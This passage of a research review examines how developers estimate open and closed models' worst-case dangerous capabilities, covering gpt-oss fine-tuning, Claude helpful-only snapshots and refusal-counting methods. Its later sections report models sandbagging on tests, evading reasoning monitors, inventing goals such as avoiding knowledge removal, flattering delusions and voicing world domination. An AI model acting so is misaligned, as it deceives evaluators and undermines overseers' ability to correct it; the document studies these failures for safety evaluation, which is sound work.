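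Nearly all of the gain on the first test came from removing refusals. On the other three, removing refusals changed little, because the questions are harmless enough that the original model already answered them. The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. Perhaps gpt-oss was already close to the limit of its ability, since it had been through a lot of reinforcement learning. But weak training would also have produced small gains. OpenAI could check whether the training was weak by running it on a copy of gpt-oss with a password-locked biology skill.

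The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 rests mainly on the two protocol tests, where it scored 11 and 6.5 points lower. It scored about the same as o3 on the other two tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI and found that the fine-tuned versions performed similarly to o3 on average.

### Cyber scores

Fine-tuning hardly helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Even after training with a browser, the version fine-tuned for cybersecurity got useful information from browsing only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned version scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges.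 No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

An attacker can also just try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts $k$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ is below 1 if a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. With $p$ = 10%, reaching a 75% success rate takes 14 attempts if they are independent ($\alpha$ = 1) but about 170 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Fitting the curve to gpt-oss's results gave an estimate of 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but would probably reveal an intruder on a live system.

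### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

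The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought this was the right rule, provided that different answers would have stopped the release. Outsiders can't check whether they would have. The evaluation group METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR also points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA and how much weight OpenAI gave it. thezvi cites another researcher's estimate of about a 25% chance that, in hindsight, gpt-oss will seem to have met the High standard.

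OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and the changes improved the study. For example, OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA and reported refusals separately from failures of ability. But the review was limited. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days, METR was not asked whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and it worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but it kept its conclusions.

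### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's two release questions concern absolute risk, which is the harm people could do with the model, and marginal risk, which is the harm its release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already public.

OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the other models, which makes gpt-oss's lead look larger than it is. The error is on the cautious side for marginal risk, because it overstates how much danger gpt-oss adds. But it also means that absolute risk is probably higher than the other models' scores indicate, and those models are already in circulation.

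Unequal training doesn't explain the whole lead. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open models even before fine-tuning. thezvi thought that one of OpenAI's charts showed a potentially substantial jump, and noted that gpt-oss is far cheaper to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end graphics processor. A smaller model can therefore add more risk than a larger one with the same score, because more people can use it.

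The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they were released. OpenAI reports that these newer models were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The case for release would have been weaker if OpenAI had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1, even though gpt-oss would have been just as dangerous.

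If every developer looks only at marginal risk, absolute risk can keep rising. Suppose a score of 60 marks serious danger, the best public model scores 50, and developers consider a gain of 3 points too small to matter. Four releases in a row could then score 53, 56, 59 and 62, putting the last one above 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider both marginal and absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to stop such a sequence, which is another reason the threshold's secrecy matters.

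### How long the estimate stays valid

OpenAI measured what it could get out of gpt-oss in mid-2025, but people will have the weights for years. Let $M(t)$ be the highest level of dangerous capability that anyone can get from the model at time $t$ after release, and $T$ the level that would make the release unacceptable. The absolute safety argument requires

$$M(t) < T \quad \text{for as long as copies of the model exist}$$

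OpenAI's result is a lower bound on $M(0)$. $M(t)$ is unlikely to fall, because methods that work will spread and OpenAI cannot recall the weights. The gap between OpenAI's result and $T$ therefore has to be large enough to cover what OpenAI missed in 2025 and what others discover later.

Wallace and colleagues say their result might be too low because they used small training sets and simple tools and did no further pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and an attacker could try to put it back. The researchers doubt that this would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same reduction in biology data. But this is weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways. A model might also resist the training, as Jang and colleagues showed in a simulation of OpenAI's biology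 set-up.

Later improvements are harder to allow for. Better scaffolding alone can raise scores sharply, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. A similar jump on the protocol tests would take gpt-oss well past o3 and the experts. Attackers may also have more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which was outside the scope of the review. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that restricted models' harmless-looking outputs can also help train other models. A challenger built from one model alone may therefore understate the risk.

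The comparison with o3 is also dated. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August 2025, OpenAI's best released models were well below High in cybersecurity. gpt-oss's weights haven't changed since then, but the tools and training data available to combine with them have probably improved a lot.

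After a release, absolute risk can therefore rise as better methods increase what people can do with gpt-oss, even while marginal risk falls because better open models reduce how much gpt-oss adds. A developer could repeat the worst-case test every few months using the best methods available at the time. The released weights couldn't be recalled, but the results would show how quickly the first estimate went out of date, and so how much safety margin the next release needs.

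### Other developers in 2026

thezvi complained in 2025 that Meta and DeepSeek released open models without any visible attempt to ask what malicious fine-tuning could do. By late 2026 at least one Chinese developer had endorsed such tests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. They want developers to test again after any material change in training, tools or release mode, and to review periodically whether a series of small increases has changed the acceptable threshold.

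They also argue that the threshold should be lower for open models than for closed ones. One reason is that a single skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without that skill can then download. OpenAI's assumption of a well-funded attacker is therefore reasonable even if the main concern is novices.

Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not mention whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning. A staged release gives the developer time to run such a test but can't replace it, because the last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release.

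Outsiders can run some of these tests once the weights are public. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software for measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, this difference grew with model size, so a reassuring result for a small model is weak evidence about a larger one from the same family.

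Closed models may need worst-case tests too, since someone could steal their weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, praised the gpt-oss tests but pointed out that OpenAI had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models and later quietly dropped the commitment.

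## How Anthropic tested Claude with and without its restrictions in 2026

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but it still needs to know what they can do without safeguards, partly because vetted customers get a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models on 1 September, therefore reports tests on three versions of one model. A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model and what risks it found.

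### Three versions of one model

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its classifiers block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted people and organisations, and Anthropic relaxes some of these blocks for them. Anthropic had introduced the same split in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Mythos still has the refusals it learned in training. In one test, Anthropic gave it 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the extra production safeguards, and Mythos refused 90.3% of the time. It helped with 98.4% of a similar set of permitted security requests. The third version is a helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model from earlier in training. Anthropic describes the snapshot's harmlessness training as "removed" in one place and "reduced" in another, so it isn't clear how much was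 left.

| Version | Training to refuse | Safeguards around the model | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Full | Strict in biology and cybersecurity | General public |
| Mythos 5.1 | Full | Relaxed for approved customers | Vetted people and organisations |
| Helpful-only snapshot | Removed or reduced | None | Anthropic's staff and selected testers |

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards. The helpful-only version comes from an earlier snapshot, so comparing it with Mythos measures the effect of the harmlessness training together with whatever else Mythos learned after Anthropic saved that snapshot.

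The two less restricted versions also correspond to different attackers. Mythos with its safeguards off shows what someone could get by defeating Fable's classifiers. The helpful-only version is closer to what someone could get by stealing the weights and training away the refusals.

The name "Mythos 5.1" refers to different set-ups in different tests. For the cyber capability tests, Anthropic turned the safeguards off. For part of its alignment audit, it turned off only the cyber classifiers. In its tests of malicious use by agents, "Mythos" meant the model without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and "Fable" meant the model on the claude.ai website with one. Any difference between their results in those tests therefore shows the effect of the system prompt, not the classifiers.

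### What the classifiers cost

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations in all traffic and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation, partly based on the probe's result. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request, as it did for Fable 5.

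The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable would score almost exactly what Opus 4.8 scores and reported results only for Mythos with its safeguards off. In one of these tests, ExploitBench, which gives a model flawed builds of Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos completed an average of 11.8 of the 16 stages of an attack. The version tested was not the helpful-only snapshot, so if it refused any tasks, the scores understate what someone who stole the model could get from it.

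Anthropic wants Fable to score lower than Mythos on cyber tests, but users lose out when it also scores lower on legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (Paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that, according to a footnote to Anthropic's results, this 5.1-point gap arose because cyber safeguards fired on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

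Anthropic gives each score a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A paired comparison would probably narrow the interval.

The gap depends on more than how often the classifiers make mistakes. If they divert a share $q$ of attempts to the older model, then

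$$\text{gap} = q\,(m - r)$$

where $m$ is Mythos's success rate on those attempts and $r$ is the success rate after the older model takes over. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. But the gap on this benchmark was only about 3 points for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chance could explain the increase. So could progress in the main model. If $q$ fell from 15% to 12% while $m - r$ rose from 20 to 42.5 points, the gap would grow from 3 to 5.1 points even though the classifiers had improved. A developer should therefore publish the diversion rate along with the gap.

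Anthropic's summary of capabilities gives separate figures for the two versions only on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it provides no estimate of the loss in other areas. These include the life sciences, where Mythos leads on most of Anthropic's benchmarks, including protein design and organic chemistry.

Switching to the older model also affects safety. When Anthropic ran its behavioural audit with the full set of safeguards, handing conversations to other models made Fable's behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because those models are less well aligned. Paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. The switch limits how capable any dangerous help can be, but it can give the user a model that is easier to manipulate. The audit doesn't isolate this effect cleanly, because the version of Mythos in the comparison lacked cyber classifiers and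 stopped blocked conversations instead of passing them on.

### Where refusals lowered the biology scores

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

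Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in three kinds of test: red teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model), uplift trials (which measure how much more people can do with the model), and the automated tests for CB-1. It therefore took several of the scores from the helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests for CB-2 used the final Mythos 5.1. These tests involve predicting and designing biological sequences with no stated harmful purpose, which presumably gave the model little reason to refuse.

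| Test | Version | Mark for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Not specified | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Not specified | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes screening | Not specified | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Biology experts' rating of uplift | Mostly helpful-only | No fixed mark, scale of 0 to 4 | Median 2 |
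| RNA prediction and design | Final Mythos 5.1 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above the mark |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | Final Mythos 5.1 | An existing protein model | Above the mark |

In the long virology tasks, a model has to plan the whole process of obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic doesn't say which snapshot scored 0.81 and 0.87. It says in its summary of the risk findings that every test in that part of the card used the final Mythos 5.1, but later says that several scores came from the helpful-only snapshot.

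If the 0.81 came from the final model, refusals may have lowered the score below the model's real ability. If it came from the helpful-only snapshot, refusals had less effect, but the final model may have improved since then. Either way, the score is best treated as a lower bound. This made little practical difference because Anthropic had already decided to treat its earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching protections to Mythos 5.1.

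The CB-2 decision was less settled and depended more on people's judgement. On the experts' scale, 2 means specific help that saves an expert meaningful time, 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is like consulting one of the world's best. No expert gave a 4. Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. With so few raters, some of that difference may reflect how well each person questioned the model. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors.

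### Weaknesses that may belong to the challenger

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak questions, sometimes misreported the literature and made poor technical estimates. Red teamers found order-of-magnitude errors, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. The model also presented optimistic plans until someone objected, then readily revised them.

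Most of these testers used the helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, possibly because training a model to comply affects more than its refusals. Anthropic saw similar faults in the final Mythos 5.1 and kept its conclusion, but said the problem modestly reduced its confidence. The snapshot also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, as the helpful-only Mythos 5 had. Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

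The calibration problem is more serious than the leftover refusals. Testers can usually see a refusal and rephrase the request or leave the task out of the score, but bad judgement looks like a lack of ability. If the helpful-only training caused some of the bad judgement, Anthropic underestimated the final model on the skills whose apparent weakness kept it below CB-2. Someone who got past the final model's refusals would have a better assistant than the red teamers had.

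Anthropic could measure this by giving both versions harmless work that needs the same judgement. It could reuse an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If some teams used the final Mythos and others the helpful-only snapshot, graders who didn't know which was which could estimate how much the snapshot's weaknesses lowered its scores. Anthropic could use the RNA and virus-shell tests to compare the two versions' technical skill.

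Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes results from a new biology exercise with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with another Claude model, Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better tools might have produced better reports.

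Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what higher score would have changed the decision. If Anthropic had named that score in advance, readers could work out whether using a slightly impaired helpful-only model as the challenger might have affected the result. Because it did not, they have to trust Anthropic's view that the effect was modest.

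### The influence-campaign test

In the September card, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive political campaign on social media. The versions with full harmlessness training refused to take part, so all the evidence about ability came from the helpful-only version.

The test places the model in simulated social networks, where it can create accounts, post and track results over several weeks. The simulation bans accounts and limits posting, as real platforms do. The model's goal is to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level.

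| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run such an operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and win people's trust and change their beliefs over time without their noticing.

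Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored at or near the simulation's maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes well between models around the threshold. The targets were simulated users played by Claude, so success with them doesn't show that the campaign would persuade real people.

The second reason could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is, because people may be harder or easier to persuade than Claude. The first can only hide ability, since a model at the top of the scale might be far more capable than its score indicates, and removing more restrictions would not reveal the difference. Anthropic is working on a more realistic test and strengthening its protections in the meantime, which is sensible when it can't interpret the result. But an inconclusive result should not reassure anyone that the model is below Tier 2.

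### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI handled refusals differently when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days after Mythos 5.1. In the biology tests, it used probes to identify refusals by the production model and counted each refusal as a success. The result is meant to be a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it never refused.

In the earlier example with 200 tasks, the production model solved 102 and the helpful-only challenger solved 130. Suppose the production model's results included 60 refusals, including the 24 on tasks that only the challenger solved.

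| Production model | Challenger solved | Challenger did not solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Refused | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Tried and failed | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

OpenAI's method gives 102 + 60 = 162 tasks, or 81%, compared with the challenger's 65%. Most of the difference comes from the 36 tasks that the production model refused and the challenger could not do. If the challenger is a good match, the production model probably could not do many of those tasks either, and 162 is too high.

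But 162 is not a true upper bound either, because it leaves out the 16 tasks that the production model tried and failed but the challenger solved. A validator with both models could count every task that either model solved or the production model refused, which gives 162 + 16 = 178. The two versions together solved 142, so on this evidence the model can do between 142 and 178 tasks, unless it could also do some of the 22 that both versions tried and failed.

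The danger threshold determines whether the choice of method matters. If it were 180 tasks, all these figures would fall below it. If it were 120, the challenger would already have crossed it, provided its training hadn't taught it the answers. At 150, the challenger's score would suggest the model was safe, while OpenAI's method would suggest it might not be. The validator would then need to examine the refused tasks, perhaps by asking experts to judge the challenger's failed attempts.

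Counting refusals as successes has a practical advantage, because it tests the model that the developer will release and nobody has to build a more dangerous one. It works best for ruling out danger. If a model stays below the threshold even when every refusal is counted as a success, it would also have stayed below the threshold if it had attempted those tasks.

However, the method is poor at tracking progress. Suppose one model attempts all 200 tasks and solves 100. Its successor has the same ability but refuses 40 tasks, 10 of which it could have solved. It solves 90, gets credit for 40 refusals and scores 130. Measured ability rises from 50% to 65% even though only the model's caution has changed. Comparing generations therefore requires separate counts of refusals and solved tasks.

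It can also give a figure that is too low. OpenAI trains its models to respond to some requests with a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the dangerous details. If a probe misclassifies such an answer as a genuine attempt, the answer counts as a failure. If 20 of the 60 refusals in the example were safe completions that the probe missed, the bound would fall from 162 to 142.

A helpful-only challenger usually has the opposite bias. Leftover refusals, an older snapshot and damage from the extra training all make the model look less capable than it is, though it can also look too capable if its training taught it new skills. Anthropic could correct for leftover refusals by using OpenAI's method of counting them as successes. If the challenger in the example refused 4 of its 70 unsolved tasks, this would raise its score only from 130 to 134, and readers could see that the refusals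 hardly mattered. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic doesn't give the number of refusals and describes them only as a small fraction.

### Ability that neither method reveals

Neither method works against sandbagging. A probe for refusals can't detect a deliberately wrong answer, so a sandbagged task counts as one of the 38 that the production model appeared to try and fail. If the challenger sandbags too, the task also counts as one of the 22 shared failures.

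Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1's use inside the company. That is only weak evidence that the model doesn't sandbag on tests of dangerous capabilities, because everyday work gives a model little reason to hide an ability. Anthropic acknowledges that a clever enough model could fool its assessments by hiding its abilities or intentions.

Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5.1 treats tests differently when it recognises them. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into written descriptions to examine transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot. In one pattern, the model thought that a test of its refusals was fake and knowingly failed it. This shows that a score can depend on what the model believes about the test, although it is not an example of sandbagging on a capability test.

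A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might catch deliberate failures, but this may be harder with Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. These adversarial tests show that Astra can hide sandbagging, but not that it chose to. Still, a clean reasoning transcript is no longer strong evidence that Astra tried its best. A better check is to fine-tune the model on similar tasks, as researchers do with password-locked models, and see whether the 22 shared failures disappear.

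### Which version a score belongs to

A system card needs to specify which version of a system each test used, because a single card may use several. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. Its jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's refusals, also attacked the model directly, without the classifiers that protect it in production. These set-ups resemble Mythos with its safeguards off more than they resemble Fable. But OpenAI tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. It also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released, so an apparent improvement between two cards might partly reflect a change in the older model.

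Anthropic states that its scores come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and that each part of the card names the version tested. That is not quite enough for the virology tasks, where readers can't tell whether the score of 0.81 came from the model that customers use or from an earlier, less restricted copy. To avoid this ambiguity, a developer could add a line next to each score stating the snapshot, how much refusal training it had, which safeguards were on, and how many tasks the model refused or passed to another model.

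The problem gets worse when an outside organisation compares developers. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs a benchmark of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It tested the Claude models with their standard blocking classifiers and the switch to a fallback model turned on, but without Anthropic's special defences against prompt injection. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra protections. A ranking based on those scores would compare systems with different protections, and some of Fable's results would partly reflect the older Claude model used as its fallback.

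## Defects of helpful-only models as a reference

Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had worse judgement than the final model. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, had already looked for such side effects in older helpful-only models. Their June 2026 study, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, found that these models often differed from the originals in much more than their refusals. A helpful-only model can therefore be fair evidence of what the production model can do, but it is poor evidence of how that model would behave.

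### Defects in five existing models

Three of the models were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The fourth was Jinx 32B, a public version of the open model Qwen3-32B. Zhao and Dong built it to answer every request (*Jinx*, 2025). The fifth was a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusals removed by abliteration, which edits the weights directly.

Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also tended to comply and then disown the answer as inappropriate if the user asked about it. A model that changes course like this could score well below its ability in a test with many exchanges.

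The researchers also tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jinx's answers to eight open-ended questions from earlier work often included suggestions of dangerous or criminal acts and wishes for world domination. It occasionally cited nonexistent system instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and its wishes were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The abliterated Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned.

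Most of the models agreed with users who expressed delusions. This could distort a red-teaming exercise, because they may encourage a tester's flawed plan where the production model would have pointed out the flaw. Most also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. The training had apparently broken their refusals without making them follow instructions consistently.

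For capability tests, the most worrying result came from Opus 4.5. The researchers repeated a test in which a model receives simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and a document implying that a high score would interfere with the goal. The helpful-only version sandbagged much more often than the ordinary one, and in its written reasoning it put the goal ahead of accuracy. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, so its better result doesn't show what it would do if it believed the situation was real. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

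The last defect is inherited. Qwen models learn in training not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers gave the share of such questions that each model refused or answered from the party's point of view:

| Model | Refused, with reasoning | Party line, with reasoning | Refused, without reasoning | Party line, without reasoning |
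|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.0% | 72.5% | 20.0% | 79.5% |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 96.5% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Jinx 32B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 6.0% | 61.0% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abliteration removed every refusal from Qwen3.5, but the questions it had refused seem mostly to have got party-line answers instead. A validator who counted only refusals would conclude that the constraint was gone. (Jinx comes from the older Qwen3-32B, so the first row is not its baseline.)

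### Where the defects come from

The developers have not published how they made most of these models, so the researchers made some of their own. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of complying with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward the same behavior. They mixed in mathematics problems to preserve the models' general skills.

This simple anti-refusal training reproduced many of the defects. The new models regretted their answers when asked, flattered users, ignored instructions to refuse, and showed some misalignment, which generally grew as training went on. Censorship, by contrast, fell in the Qwen models, even for questions in Chinese, although all the training was in English.

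As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests and did not show the striking misalignment. The harmful examples therefore seem to matter, not just fine-tuning itself. But the control covered only the supervised stage, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

The researchers also collected answers to the same harmful prompts from three models, and training on each set produced a different amount of misalignment. In the discussion, a reader who had run similar experiments reported that training on neutral, plainly worded compliance caused much less misalignment than training on eager or obedient compliance. That result is informal, but it suggests that some of what a validator observes in a challenger may depend on the tone of its training data.

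Starting from a pretrained model doesn't avoid these problems. Some pretrained models trained only on harmless mathematics transcripts followed instructions in general but still often refused harmful requests. Anti-refusal training often made pretrained models more misaligned than it made finished ones.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further fine-tuning. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocuous question about a personal problem. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. OpenAI had trained the model to provide such material on request, and it had begun to offer it unasked. Further fine-tuning on some harmless datasets raised the rate by up to three times. A validator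 who fine-tunes a helpful-only model to draw out its full ability may therefore also make its behaviour worse.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of spread is fairly predictable. The researchers measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Fine-tuned models gave worse answers to prompts closer to that centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has learned its task, so a developer may be able to avoid it by stopping early. Neither result comes from anti-refusal training, but both fit what happened with GPT-4o and the new helpful-only models.

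### Training a consistent helpful-only character

The researchers next tried to fix the defects by teaching the models a coherent helpful-only character. They wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and added questions and answers about it to both stages of training. In a further version, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution, similar to those Anthropic uses to align its ordinary Claude models.

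Both versions were less misaligned than the models with simple anti-refusal training. They rarely disowned their answers, were better at refusing when the system prompt told them to, and, in the Qwen models, censored less. They still complied with most harmful requests. But they kept agreeing with users' delusions despite training meant to stop this, and they were more misaligned when they answered without reasoning first.

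Models trained on the synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more than either the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. They did so even when the prompt gave them no goal, sometimes after inventing one, such as getting deployed or preventing developers from removing their knowledge. This made them a worse choice for measuring ability, even though they had the most consistent character.

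A repair can also hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that were trained to write insecure code under a system prompt casting them as a malicious assistant. Using this prompt only in training reduced misalignment in standard tests, but the models became misaligned again under other system prompts that were not malicious. The researchers studying helpful-only models looked for a similar effect by having their models answer harmful requests before asking them about power. Misalignment rose slightly in the document-trained models but stayed far below that of other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently.

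### Ability and disposition

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which must determine whether it will misbehave. A helpful-only challenger is better suited to capability tests, because anti-refusal training is meant to change what a model is willing to do, and its side effects are often behavioural too.

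For misuse, a validator can measure the two separately and combine them. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$E = w \times a$$

where $w$ is how often the model answers dangerous questions and $a$ is its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. If the production model answers 10% of dangerous questions and gets 60% of the harmless ones right, $E$ is 6%. If the challenger answers everything but its training has reduced its accuracy to 56%, $E$ is 56%. Neither figure is the best estimate for a thief who removes the refusals without damaging the model. That would be 1 × 60%, with willingness from the challenger and accuracy from the production model. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the method overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes.

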